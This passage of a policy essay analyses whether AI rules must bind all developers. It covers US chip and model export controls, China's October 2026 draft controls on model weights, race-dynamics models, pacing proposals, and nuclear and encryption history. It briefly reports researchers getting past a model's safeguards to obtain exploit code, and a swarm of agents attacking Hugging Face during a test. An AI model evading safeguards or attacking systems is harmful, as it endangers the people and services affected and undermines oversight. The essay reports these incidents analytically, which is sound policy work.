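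The new rule has weak points. It depends on suppliers tracing layers of ownership. It adds up computing power only within one data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company might avoid it by renting 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. Those chips could answer customers' questions but not train one large model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. China also makes its own chips. According to a GitHub record cited in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia and that production capacity was still a constraint.

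Washington could also give up the controls in negotiations with Beijing. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures within days of the rule, and Beijing can restrict minerals that American industry needs. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, without announcing a breakthrough. Their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January.

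### Eighteen days without Fable

Governments can also restrict who uses a closed model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. An Associated Press report of the same day, in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic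 Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), also describes an order aimed at foreign nationals. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the export control directive, and calls it the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. In the company's own tests, several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial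 interest in that result, and its account includes no independent replication.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in a letter that did not mention any change for Fable (Fortune, 2026). In a 30 June letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Both models were available again the next day.

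Anthropic attributes the reversal to its work with officials. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about misuse. Lutnick was vaguer, saying that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, but neither establishes whether the new classifier was enough to change officials' minds or whether the harm to American customers also mattered.

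Cutting off foreigners' access takes effect within hours and can be reversed as quickly. It is clumsy, at least until companies can check nationality, and it withholds only what foreigners cannot get elsewhere. If Anthropic's tests were right, foreigners who lost Fable could still have found the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report with a Chinese model. But they lost everything that Fable did better than its rivals, including answers that a competitor might use for training. The dates are also relevant to the dispute over whether Moonshot distilled Fable. Fable was on sale for three days in June and fifteen in July before K3's launch, so Moonshot had a little more time than the sceptics allowed.

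### China's draft of October 2026

The United States once planned to control weights directly. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to any country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) reports that officials would refuse licences by default, except for a list of allies that included Japan and South Korea. The rule did not cover published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in the chip rule of November 2026.

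Cheung and Wang concluded in August 2026 that the US government had no legal tool for controlling model weights. June's order suggests that this is too broad, since the Commerce Department could evidently restrict the export of a closed model it named. Their conclusion does hold for weights that a company has already published, and certainly for those of a Chinese company.

Beijing has more control over Chinese model weights before they are published. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad and need a licence for restricted ones. In recent years the catalogue has mostly covered fields where China dominates world production, such as rare-earth processing, according to ChinaTalk (2026).

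The draft would restrict the "core technology" of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, important intermediate versions, source code, the architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient.

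The compute test uses the same threshold, 10²⁶ operations, as President Biden's 2023 executive order, the AI Diffusion Rule and California's law SB 53. China's commerce ministry said it had referred to international practice when drafting. On 20 October, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached that threshold. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's figure of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest, a fifth of the threshold.

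The parameter test already catches four models: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. It reaches models that the compute test misses because Chinese developers favour mixture-of-experts designs like K3's, which need less training compute for their size. A common rule of thumb is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is training compute, $N$ the number of parameters active at a time and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. If Moonshot had trained K3, with its 104 billion active parameters, on 30 trillion tokens (a figure chosen only for illustration), the run would have taken about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. A model that used all 2.8 trillion parameters on every token would have taken 5 × 10²⁶, well above it. Developers could avoid the parameter test by building a model slightly under two trillion, but that would become harder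 to live with as models grow. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion.

The top-ten test is the vaguest. It refers to rankings by mainstream testing organisations and large platforms, in China or abroad, without naming any. The rankings may cover overall performance, specialised skills, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or other measures. A cheap, popular model far from the frontier might therefore qualify through usage alone. A model could also qualify by ranking among the safest, though that seems an odd reason to restrict foreign access to it.

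Separate entries in the draft cover models trained on sensitive Chinese data. They would prohibit exports of models trained on "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", which China's cyberspace regulator defines as data whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The Straits Times describes the data and parameter tests as if a model had to meet both, but two law firms, Akin in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and Jincheng Tongda & Neal in a Chinese-language guide (2026), read them as independent. The guide adds that a model could escape the "important data" entry if such data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer met several other conditions.

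What a developer may do with a model above the thresholds depends on how it reaches people abroad.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests) | No control |
| On the developer's own servers abroad | Export, possibly with an automatic licence |
| On a foreign company's servers | Export, with a licence |
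| As newly published weights | Export, possibly with an automatic licence |
| As weights that are already public | No control |

The draft is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which stopped foreigners from using a model whose weights they had never had. Under the draft, foreigners could go on using Chinese companies' models, but Beijing would decide whether they could have the weights. The easiest course for a Chinese company would be to keep its models closed and sell access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

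K3 is above the parameter threshold, but Moonshot published its weights in July, so the draft's exemption for published technology would leave them unrestricted. A successor of the same size would need some kind of clearance. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule is final.

China's commerce ministry told the South China Morning Post that open-source technology would get immediate clearance upon filing, Shivam reports, but Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what this would mean in practice. If clearance is automatic, a developer would only have to notify the ministry before publishing. Even so, the ministry would learn of each large release in advance and could start refusing releases by changing a procedure. Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues in a newspaper column, *No, China isn’t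 killing its open AI (yet)*, that Beijing is allowing open releases for now while making clear that it can stop them.

One part of the announcement took effect at once. From 16 October until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies have to register before exporting any listed technology, even under deals already in progress. Exporting includes selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad (Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives licensing model weights as an example) and transferring control of the company that owns it to a foreigner. ChinaTalk connects the last category with Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but Beijing had the deal reversed. Registration is not a licence, and ChinaTalk thinks its purpose is to give officials better data before they settle the final rules. The form includes a question about exports made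 without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases.

The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue changes as a proposal. Some companies had already become more cautious. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The draft may not be the only reason, because Alibaba had kept Qwen 3 Max closed earlier, and its managers and engineers had reportedly disagreed over whether to give up the income from selling access.

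### Why Beijing might restrict only the strongest models

Cheung and Wang anticipated such a policy in August, when they described a growing preference in Beijing for "tiered governance" of open weights. In May, at a roundtable held by China's Supreme People's Court, the legal scholar Chen Bing had proposed that developers of basic open technology should only have to file a notice. Under the proposal, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and companies would generally not open up technology that bore directly on national security. The October draft is structured similarly and leaves most AI unrestricted, requires licences for some and forbids a few things, including tools for generating malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure.

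The scholars worried that regulators would lose track of published weights. Huang Li, another Chinese researcher, wanted a ban on publishing weights that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons. The commerce ministry likewise speaks of preventing misuse. But *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, also quotes analysts who want to prevent "the outflow of core technologies". That aim is commercial and strategic, and the top-ten test serves it better than it serves safety.

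Beijing also has reasons to keep most models open. Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to a model whose weights they have. Ministries, banks and the army can run an open model offline without depending on a foreign supplier. Foreign customers who wouldn't trust a Chinese company's online service may still accept a model they can run themselves. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing today's largest models carried little risk for China. The engineer's reasons were that few people had the computers to run them on a threatening scale, and that the one country that did, the United States, had better models. That argument gets weaker as Chinese models approach the frontier.

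A shortage of computers is another reason for companies to publish their models' weights. When Moonshot does so, other companies supply the machines that serve many of its users. American chip controls may therefore have encouraged Chinese companies to give away their models, which spread capability more widely than selling access would have. Zhipu's Li Zixuan gives a different reason, saying his company switched to open weights because DeepSeek's R1 had shown that releasing them could make a company famous.

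### A 25-fold gap and a lag of months

Chinese developers are only months behind, which is puzzling if chips matter so much. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is 25 times the 2 × 10²⁵ used in the largest Chinese runs. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, the rate Pilz and colleagues give for image recognition, a developer with constant compute would need about three and a half years to make up a 25-fold gap. Published estimates of the Chinese lag range from three to fourteen months.

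Part of the answer is that Grok 4 is a poor basis for comparison. GPT-5 came out a month later and led Epoch's index, although OpenAI used only about an eighth as much compute, by Epoch's more speculative estimate. The largest Chinese training runs use about a third as much compute as GPT-5's did. At the same rate of progress, better algorithms would close that gap in around fifteen months. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5's central score on the index eight months after GPT-5 came out.

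That still leaves about seven months to explain, and distillation and knowing what works could easily account for them. Benchmarks probably also make the followers look closer than they are. These estimates are imprecise because the nine-month rate may not hold for language models, and American companies rarely disclose how much compute their newest models took, so the gap with Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra may be wider than the gap with GPT-5.

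The people who run Chinese laboratories describe a longer lag. Liang told investors that China was two years behind because it had only 5% of American computing power. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in January that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed at all. Liang may have had a reason to stress the shortage, since investors could pay for more machines. His 5% also refers to the whole country's computing power, and a laboratory can concentrate its share on one large training run. That leaves less for experiments and customers, and Moonshot ran short there after K3's launch.

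Chip controls therefore seem to have done more to limit how many people Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run than to lengthen the lag, though they may have lengthened it somewhat. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the controls have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. A lag of months doesn't show that the controls failed, because nobody knows what Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips.

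### New weights and old ones

If the developer keeps a new frontier model's weights secure, governments can confine them until someone elsewhere trains an equally good model. In cyber work, that has recently taken four to seven months. Cutting off distillation and rented chips might extend the period, but we can only guess by how much. Once a developer publishes the weights, no government can get them back.

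Very few governments need to act for this to matter. The open models nearest the frontier are Chinese, so a decision in Beijing could determine what everyone outside the United States and China can download. If Beijing began refusing licences and no other country's developers filled the gap, a ministry in Nairobi that had already downloaded K3 could keep using it indefinitely, but it would fall further behind the frontier every month.

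Other developers would probably fill some of the gap. Shivam reports that Nvidia announced a coalition in March 2026 to build open frontier models, with members including France's Mistral AI and India's Sarvam. They would first have to catch up with the Chinese models, and Washington could restrict the American ones too. The first premise, that capability will spread beyond any one country, therefore holds for models already published, but for the next generation it depends partly on whether governments keep letting companies publish them.

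## Whether wider spread requires wider rules

Suppose AI capability spreads and rules that bind only some developers fail. Whether the rules must then cover everyone able to build the technology still depends on how the dangers from separate developers combine, and on what else governments could do in the months before others catch up.

### When one careless developer is enough

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch of wall and floods everybody, so a resident gains nothing by building higher than that. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Infectious disease is similar. Countries that had eliminated smallpox could still import it until the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977.

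Some AI dangers depend on the least careful developer. If one developer's model helps somebody make a contagious virus, the virus also reaches countries with strict rules. People who want to misuse a model can pick whichever one refuses least, so nine careful developers may achieve little if the tenth is careless. By contrast, an ordinary accident, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, does limited damage, and every developer that prevents such accidents reduces the total harm, whatever the others do.

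### Ten developers and some invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Ten developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in any given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or 81.7%, which leaves an 18.3% chance of at least one disaster. In general, for $n$ developers who each carry a risk $p$, the chance is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Now suppose that a safety rule cuts the yearly risk to 0.2% for each developer it binds.

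| Case | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| No rule | 18.3% |
| Rule binds eight developers; the other two stay at 2% | 5.5% |
| Rule binds eight; the other two gain users and their risk doubles to 4% | 9.3% |
| Rule binds all ten | 2.0% |

Binding eight of the ten developers achieves nearly four-fifths of the risk reduction that binding all ten would. Extending the rule to the last two then removes almost two-thirds of the remaining risk. Advocates of a partial rule can correctly cite the first figure, and advocates of a universal rule the second. If customers leave the bound developers for the unbound ones, the partial rule loses some of its value, but it would still do some good unless each unbound developer's risk rose to about 8.9%, more than four times its starting level.

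The example assumes that the rule stays just as strict when the last two developers are included. In practice, governments may have to weaken a rule to get everyone to accept it. If a universal rule only cut each developer's risk to 1%, the total risk would be 9.6%, which is higher than under the strict rule for eight. The universal rule would have to cut each developer's risk to below about 0.56% to do better.

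It also assumes that the developers' disasters are independent, which they may not be. Developers copy each other's methods and train on each other's outputs, so they could share the same hidden flaw. In the extreme case, all developers with a 2% risk fail together or not at all, and the total risk without a rule is only 2%. Partial rules are then useless, as on Hirshleifer's island. Binding eight developers leaves the total risk at 2%, because the two unbound developers still fail whenever they would have failed before. Binding all ten cuts it to 0.2%.

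Finally, in the example, all the developers are equally capable. The danger might instead come from a particular ability, which the eight bound developers reach on 1 January and the two unbound ones reach six months later. The unbound developers would then be dangerous for only half of the first year, and the total risk for that year would be 3.6%. From the second year, it would be 5.5% again, unless people had used the six months to prepare. If their preparations halved the risk from the two latecomers, the later total would be 3.5%. If the danger came only from whichever models were the most advanced at the time, developers who always stayed behind would add nothing, and binding the eight leaders would leave a total risk of 1.6%.

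### Races

Outsiders can also raise the danger by making insiders hurry. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race between $n$ teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level between 0 and $\mu$, with every level equally likely. It then chooses a safety level $s$ from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is its skill minus $s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

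A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't mind who wins, while a team with $e = 1$ considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Take the case in which nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. All the teams choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing. But it also adds a risk of $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

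$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

with a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, twice as many teams means half as much safety. The table applies the paper's formulas to $\mu = 2$, meaning that the range of skill is twice as large as anything a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, $e=1$ | 5 teams, $e=1$ | 2 teams, $e=0.5$ | 5 teams, $e=0.5$ |
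|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The percentages are chances of disaster. More teams and more enmity generally make the race more dangerous, as one would expect. More surprisingly, so does more knowledge. But when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the danger. With $\mu = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with five teams and 3.0% with two, because only unskilled teams take risks in that case and an unskilled team seldom beats four others.

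When every team's skill is public, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the team in second place. Call that lead $\Delta$. To overtake, the runner-up would have to be less safe than the leader by more than $\Delta$. Winning would then be worth at most $s - \Delta$ to it, while letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The two are equal when

$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

so the leader can be that safe without tempting the runner-up to try. A leader whose lead is at least as large as $e$ can afford complete safety, and the team in tenth place has no effect on anyone. If AI development resembled this race, a safety agreement would need to include the developers close behind the leader and could ignore everyone else.

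That conclusion depends on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Open-weight models make this hard to accept, because a developer can lose the race to the frontier and still publish a model that helps someone attack a power station. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption in a similar model of a race between two states. They found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's carelessness contributes more to the risk relative to the winner's. A state has less reason to be cautious when the other may cause the disaster anyway.

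They also let luck play a part. If $k$ is a state's performance after it has paid for precautions, state $i$ beats state $j$ with probability

$$\frac{\exp(mk_i)}{\exp(mk_i)+\exp(mk_j)}$$

where $m$ measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when $m = 1$ and more than 99% when $m = 10$. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge only when small leads were very decisive. The Manhattan Project shows what ignorance can do. They quote Albert Einstein saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

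Nobody has measured $\mu$, $e$ or $m$ for AI, and AI companies have so far kept racing after each release, with no single finishing line. The models are mainly useful for showing which facts would matter.

### Rules for everyone, or for the leaders

The case for universal rules is strongest for dangers that a single failure could cause. Under universal rules, people who want to misuse a model would have no permissive supplier to turn to, and careful companies would not have to fear careless rivals. In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that more than 1,000 people signed. It defines pacing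 as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed within a jurisdiction, which can be one country or the world.

Members of Congress Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. An American ban would bind only developers within reach of American law. Anyone who believes that partial rules fail would still have to explain how other countries would come to accept the ban.

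A smaller agreement might be enough for now. *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China*, an editorial reprinted in Hindustan Times, argues that governments should ideally agree on international rules, especially America and China, whose models are ahead of everyone else's. Two governments can agree on a text faster than fifty, and most other countries don't have enough chips to train a frontier model. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks that even if America sets up a system alone, the rest of the world will sign up to it. In *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Gardels describes a "no-surprise rule" that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt has suggested as a starting point. Each side would tell the other before training something completely new at the frontier.

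In Armstrong and colleagues' model, Schmidt's rule could backfire if it revealed that the two countries were nearly level. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results are more favorable to the rule, provided that small leads don't decide the race. A two-country agreement would also eventually stop being enough, because falling training costs would let developers elsewhere reach whatever level the two had agreed to treat as dangerous. In September, neither government seemed eager to slow down. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and according to the blogger Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Beijing dismissed an American proposal for pacing as a "Cold War playbook".

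### Slowing down within a lead

That proposal came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to keep up. He also cited a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. He proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order. Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company with much the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law got in the way. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

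The middle step makes the coalition's slowdown depend on its lead. Amodei writes that if companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. A company with a seven-month lead, for example, can spend five months on safety and remain ahead. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*), and he considers an agreement on a global pause unlikely. He accepts that outsiders matter but rejects the conclusion that the rules must include them from the start.

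Amodei says that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the risk. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag at seven months, so a one-year slowdown would use up that lead unless Chinese laboratories slowed down too. Common Dreams reports that in a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. One such wait would take up less than half of a seven-month lead. A company that trained two or three such models a year would spend four to nine months of the year waiting, although its human researchers could keep working.

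ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could regulate on its own without necessarily needing an agreement with China. It compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another. They distil American models, buy training data that has become cheaper, and copy methods that others have already tested. The article estimates that without these advantages they would be 13 or 14 months behind. The estimate draws partly on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give American companies a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that lead. If American laboratories slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy and may slow down too.

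The same reasoning is awkward for those who also want to stop distillation, because a slowdown in America would then do less to slow China. Anthropic says that hiding its models' reasoning and blocking suspicious requests may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If those measures hold, the American lead should grow, but Chinese progress will depend less on American progress. The article's estimates also rest on scarce evidence about how much distillation helps. And the version of its plan that best protects the lead, in which companies keep developing models but release them later, wouldn't reduce the danger from models still inside a company, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test.

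Another defence of pacing rests on the American lead in computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks would let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore slow down, let its rival catch up and later pull ahead again. He adds that racing has been slower than it looks, citing the weeks or months OpenAI lost to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. This defence depends on export controls continuing to work and on China being unable to catch up by stealing model weights. The risk of theft is one reason Parrack wants to use the time gained by pacing to improve security.

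Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that anyone in Washington would ever judge the American lead over China large enough. People there told her that tighter export controls would make them more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead the United States would have to be, nobody had a clear answer, and policy seemed to be based on the assumption that a bigger lead was always better. Chinese models have kept testing behind American ones, yet commentators keep warning that China is catching up. Those who accept the test results can still point to China's engineers, data or electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian replies that power stations can't make up for missing chips.

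In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead of $e$ is sufficient. The more the leader's rival hates to lose, the larger $e$ is, but it is always finite. Amodei gives no such number. A government that meant to slow down once it was far enough ahead would have to say in advance how it would measure its lead and how large a lead would be enough. Otherwise, officials can always respond to a wider lead by demanding a still wider one. Companies may encourage such demands. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology firms have warned of Chinese competition when they wanted contracts or lighter regulation. One example is Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to the Senate in 2018.

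Trying to stay ahead may also make the race worse. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race by racing to build the most capable AI, and that it could set an example of good practice from second place. Anthropic, in a post about AI leadership in 2028, argues instead that China is most likely to engage on safety if America first defends its advantage in computing power. Gardels thinks the best time for an agreement is when the two sides are evenly matched and can both see what they stand to lose. None of them offers evidence from AI, where there has been no such agreement to study.

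### Using the lag to prepare

A government could also prepare for dangerous AI abilities to become widely available instead of trying to stop their spread. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argued for this in an April 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. As training costs fall, keeping an ability from spreading would mean controlling a growing number of people using increasingly ordinary computers. Toner calls the time between when an ability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to build defences.

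For hacking, this might mean using the leaders' models to repair software first, as Pilz and colleagues suggested. For biological weapons, it might mean requiring companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, and improving the detection of outbreaks. These measures also help against people who never use AI. They need far less international agreement than a universal rule on developers, because a hospital in Lagos can update its software even if China hasn't signed an agreement.

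Adaptation still needs some rules for the leading developers. Unless they test their models and tell defenders what they find, nobody knows when the buffer has begun. The buffer also has to be long enough. AISI estimates four to seven months for cyber skills, which may be enough to repair a browser but is hardly enough to replace the old computers in a country's water system. Toner's approach helps least where defence takes years or costs far more than attack. It doesn't help at all against a disaster that the most advanced model causes on the day a company first runs it, which was the sort of danger Amodei had in mind after the Hugging Face attack.

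### The bomb

Governments faced a version of this choice in 1945. In June, before the United States had tested an atomic bomb, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a report for the Secretary of War. They argued that secrecy could not protect an American monopoly because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics and other countries could find uranium. They estimated that rivals would need three or four years to catch up. The report recommended an international agreement to control nuclear weapons and advised against a surprise atomic attack on Japan because it would make such an agreement harder to reach.

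The Franck Report was right about the monopoly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. By then, a plan for universal rules had failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch had presented an American proposal to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, starting with mining. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan went no further.

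Each side wanted the other to take the risk of going first. Amodei's plan could run into the same difficulty, since China would have to negotiate with a coalition trying to keep its lead as large as possible.

Wider rules came more than twenty years later, after Britain, France and China had also tested bombs. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty, which other governments revised and then joined. The treaty took effect in 1970. It allowed the five countries that already had the bomb to keep it for the time being, while the others promised not to acquire it and accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. There are nine today. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American guarantees of protection also persuaded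 some allies to do without a bomb. Even so, the history better supports starting with an agreement among the leading countries, which others join later, than including everyone from the beginning.

AI resembles nuclear weapons only in some respects. Each bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the plants that make them are large and hard to hide. Inspectors count 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon. An AI model, however, can be copied as often as storage allows. Chips and large data centres are the nearest equivalent to enrichment plants, but restricting them limits only the training of new models, not the copying of existing ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency could offer countries nuclear power without the bomb, but it would be much harder to offer them an AI model that can repair software and can't find the flaws an attacker would exploit.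 Governments ran the nuclear programmes, whereas private companies build most frontier AI and earn money from spreading it.

### Published encryption

In the early 1990s, United States export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Companies could generally export only products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has $2^{40}$ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, which is few enough for a computer to try them all. Officials feared that much stronger encryption would prevent American intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages.

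In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which people could legally send abroad and scan back into a computer. That year, a French student cracked a 40-bit key in eight days using about 120 workstations. By 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that foreigners were taking their customers. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein persuaded a federal court that source code was constitutionally protected speech. In January 2000 the government let companies export most ordinary encryption products of any strength after a review, and let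 people publish source code online if they notified officials.

Governments had also tried wider rules. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, agreed to limits on encryption products sold to the general public, but exempted software that anyone could already obtain freely. The spread of encryption had led more countries to adopt rules, but the rules did not stop the spread, and about a year after the agreement the United States relaxed its own.

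Washington was able to do so partly because strong encryption protects far more people than it harms. Banks and online shops needed it, and the main losers were spies and police. An AI model that helps people design viruses can't be defended that way, even if its other abilities are useful. Encryption also stayed useful for longer than AI models do. A strong method published in 1991 could still protect messages decades later, so nobody had to keep returning to an American supplier for a better one, whereas an open-weight model falls behind within months. It is also unclear whether Bernstein's argument would protect model weights, since people write and read source code but nobody reads 2.8 trillion parameters.

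Published weights therefore resemble PGP, but training their successors requires equipment that governments can count, as they count enrichment plants. A rule about who may use K3 would need the cooperation of everyone with a copy, while one about who may train the next frontier model would need the agreement of only the few countries that have enough chips or make them.

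## The international bodies that exist and what they can do

By late 2026, governments could discuss AI at a series of summits, at the United Nations, in the G7 and in several standards committees, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was preparing to open in Shanghai. None of these bodies could order a company to test a model or delay its release.

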